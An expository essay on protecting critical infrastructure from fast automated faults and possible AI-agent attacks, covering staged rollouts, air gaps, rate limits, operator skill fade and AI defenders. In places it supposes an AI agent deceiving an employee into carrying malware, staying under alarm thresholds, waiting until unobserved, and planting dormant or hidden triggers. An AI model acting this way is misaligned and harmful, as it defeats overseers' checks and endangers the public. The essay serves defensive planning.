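After its faulty file crashed 8.5 million machines in 2024, CrowdStrike began sending new files to larger and larger groups of machines, so that it can stop or withdraw a file if machines in the early groups fail. Customers also have more control over when they receive these files. If the first group had been 0.1% of the machines that crashed, about 8,500 would have failed. Automatic reversal would have saved the others, but people would still have had to repair those 8,500 because they couldn't receive new instructions.

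If a fault affects a random share p of machines, a first group of m machines will contain at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − p)^m.

If a fault affects one machine in 1,000, a trial on 8,500 machines has an over 99.9% chance of including at least one that shows it. An attacker who has hidden harmful code in an update can avoid detection of this kind by having the code do nothing during the trial. In 2020 the software company SolarWinds discovered that intruders had hidden such code in updates to one of its products. The code waited up to two weeks before acting. A longer trial would make such a delay harder to use, but it would also delay urgent protection.

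Keeping a plant's controls on a separate network reduces the number of machines a single change can reach. Some plants use one-way links, which let data out but physically can't carry commands in. The main drawback is that engineers can't repair the plant from home.

Separation also helps less if the business can't run without its office computers. In May 2021, ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) struck the office network of Colonial Pipeline, which runs the largest fuel pipeline in the United States. The company shut the pipeline for about five days, although it found no sign that the attackers had reached the pipeline's controls. Someone can also carry a program into a system that has no network connection. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably entered on a USB stick. An AI agent might have to deceive an employee into doing this,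 which is slower than sending a command but still possible.

Physical safety systems respond without anyone recognising the danger. A relief valve opens when the pressure is high enough to push back its spring. Like the mechanical shutoff on a turbine, it has no network connection. But attackers can sometimes alter safety systems that run on software. In the 2017 attack on the Saudi petrochemical plant, the safety controllers had a physical key that could block new programs, but staff had left it in the position that allowed them.

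Software can also weaken such protection without an attacker. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, relied on software for protection that mechanical interlocks had provided in an earlier model. Between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave six patients massive overdoses. Investigators later found a similar software error in the earlier model, where the interlocks had kept the error from hurting anyone.

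A relief valve or automatic shutdown protects the equipment and the people near it, but not the customers who lose their heating. An attacker who only wants to stop production might just need to set one off.

Limiting how fast each account can make changes lets the owner choose the rate r in the formula r × T. If one account can change at most 100 machines an hour and people take 24 hours to respond, the account can change 2,400 machines. But an agent that controlled 700 accounts could change 1.68 million, so owners also need to limit the total across accounts. Knight had limits for some of its trading groups but no firm-wide limit that could stop orders. Limits also slow repairs. At 100 machines an hour, installing an urgent security update on a million machines would take more than a year, so owners need a way to raise the limit that an attacker can't use as easily.

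### Manual control and skills that fade

Staff who can run a plant by hand can shorten the recovery when automatic systems fail. After a ransomware attack in 2019, the aluminium company Norsk Hydro isolated its computers, and workers kept many of its plants running manually.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people tend to lose this ability. Designers automate everything they can and leave operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching something that hardly ever goes wrong, and they forget skills they don't use. When operators have to take over, the situation is usually abnormal, so they need more skill than they did when they ran the plant themselves every day.

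Better automation makes this worse. If a plant's automatic controls fail once in ten years, an operator will take over for real only three or four times in a career. Bainbridge also warned that the first automated plants depended on operators who had learned by running plants manually, experience that later operators would lack. She concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on operator training.

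She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator where manual control would be too risky. Both cost money and reduce efficiency somewhat. A simulator also can't prepare staff for a fault nobody has imagined.

Manual operation also gets harder as the number of devices and sites grows. A crew might manage a waterworks with 20 pumps, but nobody could balance a grid by adjusting 600,000 home inverters one at a time. One crew also couldn't help much if an AI agent disrupted every waterworks in a region on the same night.

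### Why a planner is harder to stop than a fault

Suppose a harmful change has to get past five safeguards, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all five fail together once in 100,000 attempts, which may be good enough for accidents. But an attacker might discover that a single administrator's account can switch off all five. The attacker then only has to defeat the protection on that account, and the estimate of one in 100,000 is wrong by a factor of thousands.

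In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) argue that traditional safety analysis works best when accidents come from broken parts and the rest of the system behaves predictably. Components that learn and adapt don't meet these conditions, and a system can cause harm even when every part works as intended.

Barrett and colleagues propose using a method that treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts ask which instructions would be dangerous, and why a controller might give them or fail to give a necessary one. At Knight, an analyst might have asked what would happen if the trading software never registered that it had filled an order. Barrett and colleagues say it is an open question whether their framework would work for AI far more capable than today's.

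An agent that understood a safeguard could keep its actions just below the alarm threshold, wait until people stopped watching, or deliberately trigger a shutdown that itself does harm. Skilled human attackers already do all of this, so experience with them should still be useful. One difference is that AI agents could study many more sites and keep trying for longer, so that experience would mislead owners who assume attackers are rare or tire easily.

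The most dependable safeguards work without anyone having to figure out who sent an instruction or why. If a waterworks fits a pump too small to add a dangerous dose of a chemical, the water stays safe whether the instruction came from a mistake, a criminal or an AI agent. To remove that protection, someone would have to go to the waterworks and install a bigger pump.

### Should AI guard infrastructure too?

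Such simple brakes don't exist for every danger, so defence by AI is attractive. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, lists detection at machine speed among the priorities for protecting critical infrastructure. MeriTalk reported in November 2026 that an AI model from Argonne and other US national laboratories had done grid calculations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can. At that rate, an hour's calculation would take less than a second. In April 2025, such a model might have identified within the last 84 seconds which equipment Spain's operators should connect, but they would still have had to connect it by hand.

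In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) consider how much embodied AI, which controls robots and other physical machines, should do alone. They would let it act alone, within preset limits, on tasks that people are too slow to do, such as balancing a power grid within milliseconds. During routine operation, a person would supervise the AI and could override it. The AI would need a person's approval before restoring service after a failure, and in a crisis people would set the goals and limits.

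Sharma and Pursiainen want people in charge of crises because AI that learned from past data may behave unpredictably in a new situation. But a new situation can develop within seconds, as it did in Spain, and then people are too slow to respond and the AI is unreliable. Sharma and Pursiainen expect systems to switch between levels of human control when necessary, but handing over control takes time and, if Bainbridge is right, the person receiving it may be out of practice.

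Human approval can also be weak protection. Thapa and colleagues imagine an attacker altering one of the manuals or incident reports that a grid company's AI assistant reads. The assistant then recommends a dangerous change that looks reasonable, and a tired, rushed operator accepts it. Thapa and colleagues recommend giving such systems narrow permissions, isolating them from other equipment, keeping a way to undo their actions, and requiring approval for serious ones. In their example the approval failed, so the other three safeguards would have had to contain the damage.

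The main objection to giving a defensive AI system authority is that it becomes another fast part in a tightly coupled system. In the flash crash, software that protected individual firms removed buyers from the whole market. CrowdStrike's Falcon, also a defensive program, could crash so many machines because customers had given it deep access and allowed fast updates. If 100 utilities bought the same AI defender, one bad judgement could disconnect equipment at all of them. Sharma and Pursiainen add that attackers could tamper with a defender so that it seems to work normally until they activate a hidden instruction.

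False alarms would also do far more harm on a grid than in an office. If an AI defender wrongly disconnected 1,000 office computers a day for five minutes each, only three or four would be offline at any moment, but no power company could accept 1,000 needless substation disconnections a day.

It makes sense to let AI freeze an account or hold back an update immediately, as long as either action ends automatically unless a person extends it. An AI system that can cut off a town's electricity should need much stronger evidence that it works, and its owner should set limits on its actions that the system can't change. These limits would sometimes block a correct action, but that would probably do less harm than letting a single program cut off power to every town it protects.

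### Slow construction as an accidental safeguard

Building permits and the scarcity of gearboxes both give people time to respond, although neither exists to slow down AI. Officials and neighbours can learn about a factory from its permit application before it is built. Someone who wanted parts for a million robots would have to order them from a few manufacturers, who would probably wonder what they were for.

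A single three-year delay at the start would leave an industry that doubles every year at an eighth of the size it would otherwise have reached by any later date, but it wouldn't slow the growth that followed. If every new factory had to wait three years after its owners had paid for the equipment, the doubling time would rise from 12 months to about 29, according to the delay formula for self-expanding industry. Owners could avoid much of this slowdown by applying for permits years in advance.

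The same delays hold up projects that would make people safer. A slow permit can delay a power line that would help a region recover from a blackout. The shortage of large transformers limits how fast anyone can build new data centres, but it also means a city may wait two years to replace one that burns out.

Little would be lost if AI shortened the time projects spend queued behind duplicate applications, because that wait produces no useful information. Skipping reviews altogether is riskier. A utility's engineering study, for example, might reveal that a new data centre would disconnect at the first dip in voltage. When Mississippi's regulators let xAI run its turbines before it had a permit, people could object only after the turbines had started.

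A shortage of parts would also stop being a safeguard once an automated industry could make its own, and permits help only while a government is willing to refuse them. To get a warning without delaying orders, a government could require manufacturers to report very large orders for robots and their scarcest parts, much as American banks already report cash transactions above $10,000 without making the customer wait. The reports would be useful only if somebody read them, and nobody read Knight's 97 emails.
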